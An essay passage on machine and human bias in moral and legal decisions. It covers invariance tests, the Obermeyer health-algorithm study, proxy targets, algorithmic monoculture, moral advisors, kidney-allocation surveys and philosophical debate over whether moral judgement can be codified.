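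A defendant can arouse sympathy with or without giving a reason for leniency. If a woman stole medicine for her sick child, her motive is a reason to treat her more leniently, at least in sentencing, and many people would say the same of anyone else in her position. A defendant with a gentle voice and tears in his eyes also arouses sympathy, but his voice is no reason to treat him differently.

An invariance test could distinguish bias from sensitivity to a morally relevant reason. Researchers could keep the sick child in the file but describe the theft in flat official language, then keep the emotional language but remove the child. A judge who responded to the child in both styles would be responding to a reason, while one who responded only to the style would be biased. Comparing a sympathetic portrait with an unsympathetic one can't show which kind of judge took part, so the federal judges'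 sensitivity might have been a weakness, a virtue or some of each.

The same doubt applies to the models. Ignoring the gentle voice is impartial, but ignoring the sick child in a decision about mercy would mean missing something that matters. Katz and Zamir provide the best evidence on which of these the models are doing. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. So they could respond to considerations of justice when instructed to, but they did not balance those considerations against the law, as the people in the experiments did. Prompting them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

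Newer models may be better at this. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark of legal judgment, sorts answers by whether they come closest to a sound judgment, a rigid application of the rules, or discretion without proper grounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest to the sound judgment in 91% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%. Sonnet 5 was too rigid in 12% of cases and too free in 4%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, was more often too free (45%) than too rigid (20%). The scores depend on someone's view of what a sound judgment is, but they suggest that language models are not inherently rigid.

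The remaining difficulty is clearest in a case outside the courts, that of the patient who missed dialysis appointments because she was nursing her dying father. A hospital might have a rule that moves patients who miss appointments down the kidney waiting list, since they may also miss the medicines that protect a transplant. A model like those Katz and Zamir tested might apply the rule and ignore her father if told to follow policy, or excuse her and ignore the rule if told to be fair. A good committee would want to know whether her reason for missing dialysis made her any less likely to take the medicines.

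## Under what conditions would a machine be less biased than a person?

One formula did better than New York's bail judges in a simulation, while another did worse than a judge in Wisconsin. A defendant's charm didn't affect language models' decisions, but the models were biased towards the word "no". These results are too mixed to support a general verdict on machines, but they suggest what a machine would need to be less biased than a person. Six conditions seem to matter most. Each is a matter of degree, and a machine that falls a little short may still do better than the person it replaces.

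### The standard does not come from the biased decisions

The easiest way to teach a machine to decide is to train it to match thousands of past decisions made by people. If those decisions were biased, a machine that matches them perfectly will be just as biased. The usual accuracy test won't reveal this, because it compares the machine's answers with decisions made by the same people.

Some hiring programs have this flaw. They predict supervisors' ratings, and race and gender biases affect those ratings, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues point out in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

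Learning from many people does remove their noise. Suppose that all the judges in a court share a bias *b*, and that each also has independent noise with standard deviation *s*. The average of *n* judges' sentences then has a mean squared error of

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

If judges have a bias of 1 year and noise of 2 years, a single judge has a mean squared error of 5, while the average of 100 judges has a mean squared error of 1.04. A machine that learned to give this average would be much more accurate than a typical judge but exactly as biased. The New York model that imitated the judges and outperformed them may have been such a machine.

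The bail formulas come closer to meeting the condition when they predict whether a defendant will return to court, because the court records an absence regardless of what the judge expected. Arrests are a less independent measure, because the police decide whom to arrest.

People still have to choose the standard, but it only has to come from a source other than the decisions that need correcting, such as a hospital rule adopted before anyone knew which patients it would favour.

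### The training target measures what matters

Developers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, programs like it scored about 200 million people a year.

The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

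The program did not use race as an input, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

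The bias arose because the developers had trained the program to predict medical costs, which are easy to find in insurance claims, while the health systems wanted to find the people with the greatest needs. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to a clinic, jobs and child care that compete for time, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

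Suppose, for illustration, that each extra illness adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs. If a Black patient costs $1,800 less than an equally ill white patient, he needs 0.9 more illnesses to get the same score. A program that predicted costs more accurately would not have helped him, because, in the researchers' words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

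They then trained three new programs in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each program placed in the top 3%:

| What the program predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
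| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these targets, but predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

Doctors had the chance to correct the original program's bias but did little to reduce it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the health system had used only the score, drawing patients at random from each score band, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

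The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the program's other inputs and its training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

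Since then, the researchers have offered other developers free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a tool meant to detect a biased target from a small sample, in this case 1,024 patients. But developers still predict costs. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a model for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Its developers checked for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs in each racial group. That check makes sense for planning a budget, but the program from 2019 would have passed it.

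The 2019 study doesn't show how fairly doctors would have chosen without any program. A count of illnesses is also an imperfect target, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not always the ones whom extra care would help most.

### The inputs include the facts that matter

A machine can't use a fact that nobody recorded. The few bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have made good use of information that wasn't in the data. A hospital could fix some of these gaps by adding a field to its records, such as the reason a patient missed dialysis.

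*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a machine every available fact can make its predictions worse when its target is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about.

Suppose two men each have three previous arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so he probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, and he may be less likely to commit another. But he is more likely to be arrested if he does, so a formula trained to predict arrests will give him the higher risk score.

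Here is an invented case in which half of the men with this record live in each kind of neighbourhood:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Will commit another crime | 30% | 40% |
| Will be arrested for one | 24% | 16% |
| Score from a formula that uses the neighbourhood | 24% | 16% |
| Score from a formula that does not | 20% | 20% |

Both formulas underestimate crime, but the one that uses more information also ranks the men in the wrong order. Its errors are 6 and 24 points, so its average squared error is 306. The simpler formula's errors are 10 and 20 points, so its average is 250.

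Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. Adding an input changes the average squared error by

*V* − 2*C*

*V* is how much the new input makes the predictions vary among people whose other inputs are the same, and *C* is the covariance between those predictions and the truth. In the example, *V* is 16 and *C* is −20, so the error rises by 56. Since *V* is never negative, an input that moves the predictions in the wrong direction, so that *C* is negative, always increases the error. An input that moves them in the right direction still increases the error if *C* is less than half of *V*.

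The researchers also tested this on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which resembled the real records. They trained two programs to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic facts such as race and age. The simpler program found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, however many places the care programme had. It also enrolled more Black patients.

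Developers can compare a machine's bias with a person's only if they know the true outcomes for at least some of the people being judged. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so whether a bail formula should include a defendant's neighbourhood depends partly on an assumption about how crime differs between neighbourhoods.

### Training adds no new bias

A machine can also acquire a bias that nobody had. Suppose the same test result means a 10% risk of kidney failure in one group of patients and a 20% risk in another, perhaps because patients in the other group tend to see a doctor later. If 95% of the training cases come from the first group and the program has no record of who belongs to which, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is

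0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%

This is half a point too high for the majority and 9.5 points too low for the minority. The program has minimised its average error, as its developers intended, by putting nearly all of the error on the minority.

Telling the program which group a patient belongs to would fix this, but then two patients with otherwise identical files would get different scores because of their group. The Medicaid model's developers suspected that leaving out race might make the model underestimate minority patients' risk even more, so they ran their analysis both with and without race. They also tried training the model on fewer white patients.

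Language models go through several stages of training, and a later stage can introduce a bias. Training as an assistant seems to have introduced the leaning towards "no". A developer can look for such changes by running the same invariance test before and after each stage, though a test can only find a bias that someone has thought to look for.

### Anyone can rerun the case with one feature changed

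Invariance tests are easy to run on a program but hard to run on a person. A judge who sees the same file under two names may remember the first version when she reads the second. If a different judge reads the second version, any difference between the decisions may be due to the judges rather than the names. A judge may also behave better if she suspects a test.

Detecting a small bias takes many decisions. To reliably detect a gap of two percentage points in decisions that are otherwise evenly split, a tester needs roughly 10,000 decisions under each name. A program can make that many in an afternoon, which no judge could do. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect for reasons like this, if the law requires developers to keep the necessary records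 and open them to inspection.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, adds that nobody can bribe an AI system, whereas a person who matches kidney donors with patients could in principle take money to favour a particular patient. This benefit shrinks if people can overrule the system whenever they like, but its mistakes are more dangerous if nobody can overrule it. As a compromise, Conitzer suggests letting human judges overrule the system only if a large majority of them agree.

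The health program would have passed a test like this because it did not use race as an input. To find the bias, researchers needed medical records and a level of access to the program that commercial developers rarely give.

In an article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn that experiments that change a detail such as a name can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a trait like ethnicity are as easy to change. In their example, a work visa applicant's country influences both her religion and her chance of a visa. If a program considers her country but not her religion, changing "Muslim" to "Christian" on the form won't change the decision, though the program may still refuse most Muslims.

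Kusner and Loftus would ask instead whether she would have got the visa if she had been a Christian, allowing for anything else that might have been different as a result. Answering that requires a model of what causes what, and the data alone usually can't show which model is right. The simple test can therefore prove that a program is biased, but a program that passes may still be biased.

### The same error does not happen everywhere

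A machine could be less biased than each person it replaces and still leave some people worse off. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use one program with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten.

The average applicant gets one wrongful rejection whether the ten employers decide independently or share a program. If they decide independently, about 65% of applicants get at least one. If they share a program, 90% get none and the other 10% get all ten, which leaves them with no job and nowhere else to apply.

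Human mistakes are not fully independent either, because people share prejudices. But a shared prejudice usually doesn't lead every employer to reject the same applicant. If each of the ten employers had an even chance of rejecting a good applicant from a disliked group, and these chances were independent, all ten would reject only about one such applicant in a thousand.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any of them would be alone. After one employer hires the top candidate, the next picks from the rest of the same list, including any mistakes that a fresh evaluation might have caught. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022),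 Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people, so even different programs can make the same mistakes.

In health care, switching to another supplier's program might not have reduced the bias. A Society of Actuaries report judged ten widely used programs by how well they predicted costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues say the whole industry takes this approach. But when many hospitals use the same program, one repair can fix the problem at all of them, whereas someone would have to persuade human decision-makers one by one.

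### An observer who knows everything

Philosophers described an unbiased judge, the ideal observer, long before anyone tried to build one. The best-known version comes from Roderick Firth's work in the early 1950s. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise like a normal person.

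An ideal observer would meet several of the conditions perfectly, but only because it is defined that way. Jonathan Harrison objected in 1956 that certainly nothing fits that definition.

A less obvious problem is deciding which facts to give a real machine. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that Firth gave his observer all the facts, not just the morally relevant ones, because choosing the relevant ones would already require a moral view. Designers of a real machine have to make that choice. They make a moral judgement, for example, when they decide whether a kidney allocation program should record how many children a patient has.

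### An advisor that uses your own values

Giubilini and Savulescu leave that judgement to the user. They propose an "artificial moral advisor", a program that would learn a person's principles, collect the facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles. Someone who cared about animals could ask it where to eat. If she couldn't state her principles, it could ask what she thought was right in various situations and infer them from her answers. It could also rank the alternatives to show her how far each fell short.

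Because the user's principles are separate from her hurried choices, the advisor could use them to correct choices that don't fit. But it would follow a bigot's principles just as closely. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have experts add "moral filters", for example to block advice to kill or steal. They accept that killing is occasionally right, but think such cases are rare enough for people to handle without the program.

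In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) doubt that even simple filters would work. A rule against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned shops. Their main objection is that the proposal assumes people have stable values to enter. Psychological research suggests that people partly construct their values to suit the situation, so a person can never tell the program what she really believes without some bias. Values also change. A person might care much more about racial justice after watching the video of George Floyd's murder, but her advisor would still apply the values she had entered earlier.

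Liu and colleagues are right that no moment is free of bias, but a surgeon filling in a questionnaire on a quiet afternoon has advantages over the same surgeon at 3 a.m. The difference may be smaller than we'd hope, because philosophers who took time to reflect were still affected by the order of the cases. The advisor might guard against bias better by asking its questions in several orders, on several days, and showing the user where her answers conflict.

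Giubilini and Savulescu think such conflicts can be useful. If a utilitarian's advisor tells her to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. In the second case, the advice would have changed her principles instead of her choice, which could be an improvement or an excuse. They argue for such an advisor but don't test one, so their work doesn't show whether it would make people less biased.

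### Learning who should get a kidney

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a method that researchers can test. They start by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They then tidy the list, add features that ethicists have proposed, and show the result to new participants.

In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents agreed that race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not count. Almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. Most would also count smoking and alcohol or drug abuse. Respondents disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependants.

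Next, participants choose between pairs of patients, one of whom might be younger while the other has waited longer. They can also choose to toss a coin, which shows which differences they think too small to matter. Nobody could answer every possible question. With only ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of patient and 523,776 pairs, so the researchers have to pick the most informative ones. A program then learns to predict each participant's choices. (How such weights should be set is a separate problem.)

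The last step is to correct the predictions for bias, ignorance and confusion. In a simple version, a model might represent the pull towards patient A as

*w*₁ × (difference in urgency) + *w*₂ × (difference in waiting time) + *b* × (difference in race)

If *b* isn't zero, race affects this person's choices. The researchers can remove that term and keep the others. They need the data on race to do this, because otherwise the term for a related fact, such as postcode, could include part of the effect of race.

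Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more medical information than others and comparing their choices. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned similarly when he argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could look for confusion by describing patients by three features, then six, then nine. A participant who gives great weight to age only when there are nine features may have been overwhelmed, although age might actually matter more in combination with the other features. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these ideas.

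The surgeon could then consult a model of his own corrected judgement. If its answer matched his, he could be more confident. If not, he would have a reason to stop and perhaps call a colleague.

This depends on the surgeon having a fairly steady judgement to model. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and they were less stable when they found the decision difficult. A survey that asks each question once would therefore record some passing moods as values. Asking repeatedly would help, because random changes tend to average out. If a surgeon chose patient A on seven days out of ten, the model could show him a 70% chance of choosing A instead of a verdict, so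 that he could see he was torn.

The method would still miss any bias that all the participants shared and nobody thought to test for. Its model would be a less noisy version of the participants, like the average of the 100 judges.

### Is the correction circular?

Someone must decide which influences count as biases before a program can remove them. One objection is that if people's moral judgement is too biased to trust, we can't trust them to make that decision either.

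People can recognise a bias in general even if they can't resist it in a particular case. A teacher may be unable to stop herself marking a favourite pupil generously, but she can still cover the names on exam papers. To do that, she only has to judge that names should not affect marks, which is much easier than forming an unbiased opinion of each pupil. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that people criticise others for being ignorant, emotional or prejudiced, but fail to apply the same standards to themselves. A program that corrected for ignorance, emotion and prejudice would apply standards that people already accept.

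There is modest evidence that general judgements are steadier than verdicts on particular cases. The order in which philosophers saw the cases affected their verdicts more clearly than it affected the principles they endorsed.

A general judgement can be steady and still be wrong. In a slave-owning society, free people answering a survey might well have listed race among the things that *should* count, and a program that followed their answers would have applied that view more consistently than people did. The reply to the circularity objection works when people fall short of a good standard, but someone has to challenge a bad one.

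Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice could prompt such a challenge, but they admit that users would judge the advisor by the same principles they gave it. The hardest question in the kidney surveys is therefore how to treat features on which people disagree. If a majority wants criminal records to count against patients, those with convictions will move down the list. Testing the program could not show whether this is a bias, because the program would be doing what the majority asked.

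## Can moral judgement be written down as rules, and does a learning machine need it to be?

The kidney surveys and the artificial moral advisor both start from a list, either of features that should count or of principles that a person holds. Some philosophers think nobody could ever complete such a list, and that machines therefore can't make moral judgements at all. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this in 2015, in an article about autonomous weapons:

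1. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a finite list of principles.
2. Machines can only follow such a list.
3. So machines cannot replicate moral judgement.

They meant this to apply to every future machine, however good its sensors or fast its chips. (They had a separate objection about acting for the right reasons.) But they accepted that a machine might make fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as misidentifying a target or firing too late. A machine could therefore do less harm than a soldier even if it lacked moral judgement.

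### Why the list might never be complete

In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three young sons not to go in the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. She then found that they had eaten the daisies on the table. She could have added a rule about daisies, but the boys would probably have found something else to eat.

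Aristotle thought that ethics in general was like this. He held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part" and that judging a particular case depends on perception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). The philosopher John McDowell developed the idea in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that however carefully someone wrote down her moral outlook as a code, applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases. This could happen without her changing her mind, because no code could have captured her outlook.

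McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the right act will upset someone. For example, a teacher should give the prize to the pupil who earned it, even if another pupil will cry. To be kind in the right way, the teacher must also notice what is fair, so nobody could write the rules of kindness without including fairness, and eventually every other virtue.

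McDowell also argued from hard cases, as the lecture handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) explains. Two people may argue until they run out of reasons and one can only say, "You just don't see it." McDowell's point is that if moral judgement were deduction from principles, such a case wouldn't really be hard, because they would only need to be cleverer. This argument seems weaker, because two good players can fail to solve a chess problem even though the rules of chess settle the answer.

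Jonathan Dancy, the best-known "particularist", thinks that any consideration can count in favour of an act in one context and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in favour, but *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* points out that a sadist's pleasure in watching someone suffer makes things worse, even if the victim never learns of it. Dancy's view is called holism about reasons. The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason always counts in the same direction.

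Holism alone doesn't rule out principles, because a principle can include the exception. Let *P* be 1 if an act gives someone pleasure and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S* be 1 if the pleasure is in another person's suffering. Then one could write

value of the pleasure = 2*P* − 5*PS*

which gives +2 for ordinary pleasure and −3 for the sadist's.

A particularist can reply that the exception has exceptions. Suppose a doctor pricks the foot of a man who has had no feeling in his legs for a month, and is delighted when he winces. Her pleasure in his pain is not wrong. The formula now needs another term, and the list of terms it needs may be endless.

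### Principles that still need judgement

A defender of principles could reply that the doctor is pleased by the man's recovery, and that the pain matters to her only as a sign of it. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) similarly objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. He also finds it hard to believe that some principles ever reverse, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being counts against an act.

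Particularists also have to explain why some considerations matter much more often than others. If anything can be a reason in the right context, then the colour of someone's shoelaces can be one too. But McKeever and Ridge insist in *Turning on Default Reasons* that shoelaces surely differ in an important way from things like pain or promises.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross took a middle position in 1930. He listed several duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others. Each duty always counts, but any of them can be outweighed by others. Berker explains in *Particular Reasons* that people who propose such lists hope several principles will cover morality better than one, while leaving judgement an essential role in deciding what to do.

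If Ross is right, a finite list of duties exists, but it doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Purves and his colleagues could therefore accept Ross's list and keep their first premise. Many other defenders of principles agree that applying rules takes judgement. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions.

A principle can also be true without being much use to a programmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that guide people's decisions, and compares the first kind to "buy low and sell high". The saying explains what success in the stock market is, but it won't help anyone decide which shares to buy.

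### Ross's duties in a program

The Andersons tried to put Ross's approach into software with a medical program that scored each option on three duties. Ross had left conflicts between duties to the judgement of thoughtful people, so the Andersons had their program learn from ethicists.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discuss another of the Andersons' cases. A patient doesn't want to take a medicine at the prescribed time, though it would make her a little more comfortable, and a reminder system must either notify an overseer or not. The options might score as follows:

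| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons relied on the work of medical ethicists for the right answer, which was not to notify.

Hooker and Kim object that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's, and the finding that philosophers' judgements change with the order in which they see cases supports this. They also reject the Andersons' proposal to keep machines out of cases on which ethicists disagree, because not choosing is also a choice. For example, a reminder system that does nothing because ethicists disagree has in effect left the overseer uninformed.

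Their third objection concerns the scores. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends a manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders would each gain one point of benefit, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. It is hard to see why the wrong done to her should depend on how many people profit from it.

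This is a good objection to adding up the scores, but the Andersons' program didn't have to do that. The principle it learned never allowed a doctor to challenge a fully autonomous refusal, however large the benefit. But the program had learned only from cases with a single patient, so its training didn't cover the manager and the shareholders.

Hooker and Kim would rather derive rules from a test of consistency. Roughly, a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. For example, an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting might use his siren to get through traffic. If every driver in a hurry did this, the city would crack down and he could no longer do it, so his plan fails the test.

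But suppose he describes his reasons more narrowly, as being late for a meeting with his boss in heavy traffic. That happens so rarely that the city might never crack down, and his plan passes the test. Hooker and Kim therefore require him to state his reasons as generally as he actually holds them. If he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, the meeting was not his real reason. So before a machine can apply the test, somebody has to work out his real reasons by some other means.

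### A table instead of principles

The second premise of the argument is much weaker than the first. Every program follows instructions, but those instructions needn't be moral principles. In a neural network, the kind of program behind language models, the instructions are mostly for multiplying and adding numbers, and none is a rule about promises or pain.

An imaginary machine shows why the difference matters. Suppose that it receives each case as a description of exactly 1,000 characters, counting spaces, and that there are 30 possible characters. The number of possible descriptions is then

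30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

This number is finite, though vastly larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A hypothetical table could therefore list the right verdict next to every description that makes sense. A program that looked up each case in the table would always be right, without using any principles, so the verdicts would be computable even if morality could not be codified.

Philosophers on both sides of the debate don't use the word "principle" broadly enough for the table to count as a very long list of principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, most of them think that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This seems to imply that some enormous generalisation correctly links non-moral facts to moral verdicts. They don't call this generalisation a principle, because it is mostly a list of alternatives and explains nothing. If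 they are right, the table is a counterexample to the second premise. If the table does count as a list of principles, the first premise is false for these cases.

Purves and his colleagues could reply that looking up an answer isn't moral judgement. That may be true, but it is only an objection to how the machine reaches its verdicts.

The table shows only that a program with the right answers could exist. Nobody could build the table or fill it in, and if the number of possible cases is infinite, there may be no such program. Seo and Thorson raise a similar problem about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose computers reported an American missile attack in September 1983. His orders were to pass the warning on, but he correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Seo and Thorson think that some set of rules must exist that would have produced his decision, but they ask how a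 programmer could have identified those rules for such a rare situation.

The table also depends on what the descriptions include. Two patients with identical charts would have to get the same verdict, even if only one of them had a good reason for missing dialysis.

### Learning from examples

A learning program needs far fewer cases than the table. Its developers give it examples with verdicts, and it looks for a pattern that also covers new cases. Nobody has to state the pattern, so holism is not an obstacle in itself. With enough examples, a program could learn to treat the sadist's pleasure differently from other pleasures without anyone writing a rule about sadists.

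Particularists have unintentionally weakened one argument against machine moral judgement. Donnan (2008) reports in *Philosophical Society's Members' Day 2008 Presentation* that Dancy defines particularism as the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a suitable supply of principles. If people can judge well without principles, a machine's lack of principles can't be what prevents it from judging well. Critics need to name something else that people have and machines lack.

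In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) focus on practical wisdom, which Aristotle described as the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn to behave like a nice teenager, who means well and acts well in ordinary situations. But they don't think it could become a wise adult, who knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. When honesty conflicts with kindness, they say, a learning machine can only weight the two arbitrarily.

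One of their examples is Sparrow, a chatbot that the AI company DeepMind trained to follow a list of rules. It followed them fairly reliably but couldn't choose between two rules that conflicted. Sparrow dates from 2022, and the legal experiments with later models gave mixed evidence about whether those models can balance conflicting demands.

Groff and Symons also set a high standard for machines. They note that, in Aristotle's view, even adults can't deliberate wisely when they are busy or distracted, as the surgeon is at 3 a.m. A machine that was only as good as a nice teenager might still be less biased than the surgeon, but few patients would accept a teenager's judgement in place of the surgeon's.

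*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) raises a different worry about learning from examples, which is that a record of what people do or approve of doesn't show what they ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist messages, and it soon wrote racist messages itself. *Do androids dream of being good people?* similarly argues that the approach of the Moral Machine, an experiment in machine ethics, reduces ethics to imitating the majority.

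Kim and colleagues conclude that developers need independent principles to judge whether the training examples are any good. Developers do need some way to judge them. But if McDowell is right, a sensible person can often see that an example is bad without having a principle that covers it, just as people could see what was wrong with Tay without a complete moral theory.

### Going on in the same way

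Good examples may still not be enough, because any finite set of them fits many different patterns. Suppose patients are described by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 kinds of patient, and a program learns the correct verdict, yes or no, for 1,000 of them. The other 24 verdicts can be filled in 16,777,216 ways, all of which fit the examples. For any one of the missing cases, the verdict is "yes" in half of these ways and "no" in the other half.

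More than one pattern can fit the same examples, so a learning program must choose between them using assumptions built into its design, such as a preference for simple patterns. On Gabbrielle Johnson's functional account of bias, these assumptions are biases too.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described the same problem in a pupil who is learning to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, he says that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that". In 1982 Saul Kripke went further, arguing that no fact about a person, including anything in her mind, settles which of these rules she has meant.

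McDowell used the example to attack a common assumption about reason, which he called a prejudice. As *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) explains, we normally think that rational people act consistently, and that they can do so only by following some general rule. McDowell argued that even in arithmetic, we shouldn't picture a rule in the mind that mechanically produces each new answer.

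This problem doesn't by itself rule out machines in ethics, because it applies to pocket calculators too. A calculator's past answers fit infinitely many rules, but we trust it with new sums because its designers knew how it should answer them and people can check the results. In ethics, perhaps nobody can say in advance how new cases should be decided.

Moral examples could also be much harder to generalise from than numerical ones. *Particularism, Holism and Atomism* explains that some particularists think moral properties are "shapeless", meaning that if you described every cruel act in purely non-moral terms, such as who moved, what they said and what happened next, you would find no pattern common to them all. A program that learned from such descriptions might memorise its examples and then do no better than chance on new ones.

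But people also learn what "cruel" means from a limited number of examples, and they can apply the word to new cases. In 2000 the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that this would be a mystery if there were no pattern to find. A particularist can answer that people find the pattern only because they already share human concerns, such as fear of pain and humiliation. That would explain why a machine without those concerns might miss it.

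Shapelessness is probably a bigger problem for some machines than for others. An armed robot has only its sensor readings, and a risk score has only a few recorded facts. A language model learns from text in which people have already described acts as cruel, petty or brave, so it can use their moral judgements instead of having to work out what cruelty is from physical movements. The surgeon who types in the story of the dying father has also made part of the moral judgement by choosing which facts to mention.

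### Do people have the same problem?

People also learn from finitely many examples, so the difference must be in how they continue them. Seo and Thorson, following Wittgenstein, think people learn rules by taking part in a community that corrects them. The pupil who writes 1004 hears that he is wrong, tries again, and eventually continues as everyone else does. They contrast this with GPT-3, an early language model that learned from a fixed body of text and had no such exchange.

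That contrast is less sharp now that developers train assistants further, often by having people rate their answers. But a company chooses those raters, while a person grows up among neighbours who may object years later. Seo and Thorson accept that a machine could one day take part in moral discussion, but they worry that machines would argue so fast, and in such numbers, that people's shared moral rules would shift to suit the machines.

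Correction by a community works better for arithmetic than for ethics. Everyone agrees that 1002 comes after 1000 when counting by twos, but people disagree about abortion and the death penalty, and it is unclear whose corrections should count. A whole community can also be wrong, as slave-owning societies were about slavery.

People and machines therefore share the problem in principle, but people have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, which makes them likely to generalise from familiar cases in similar ways. A machine may agree with people on every case they have checked and then judge the next one differently.

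### New cases for language models

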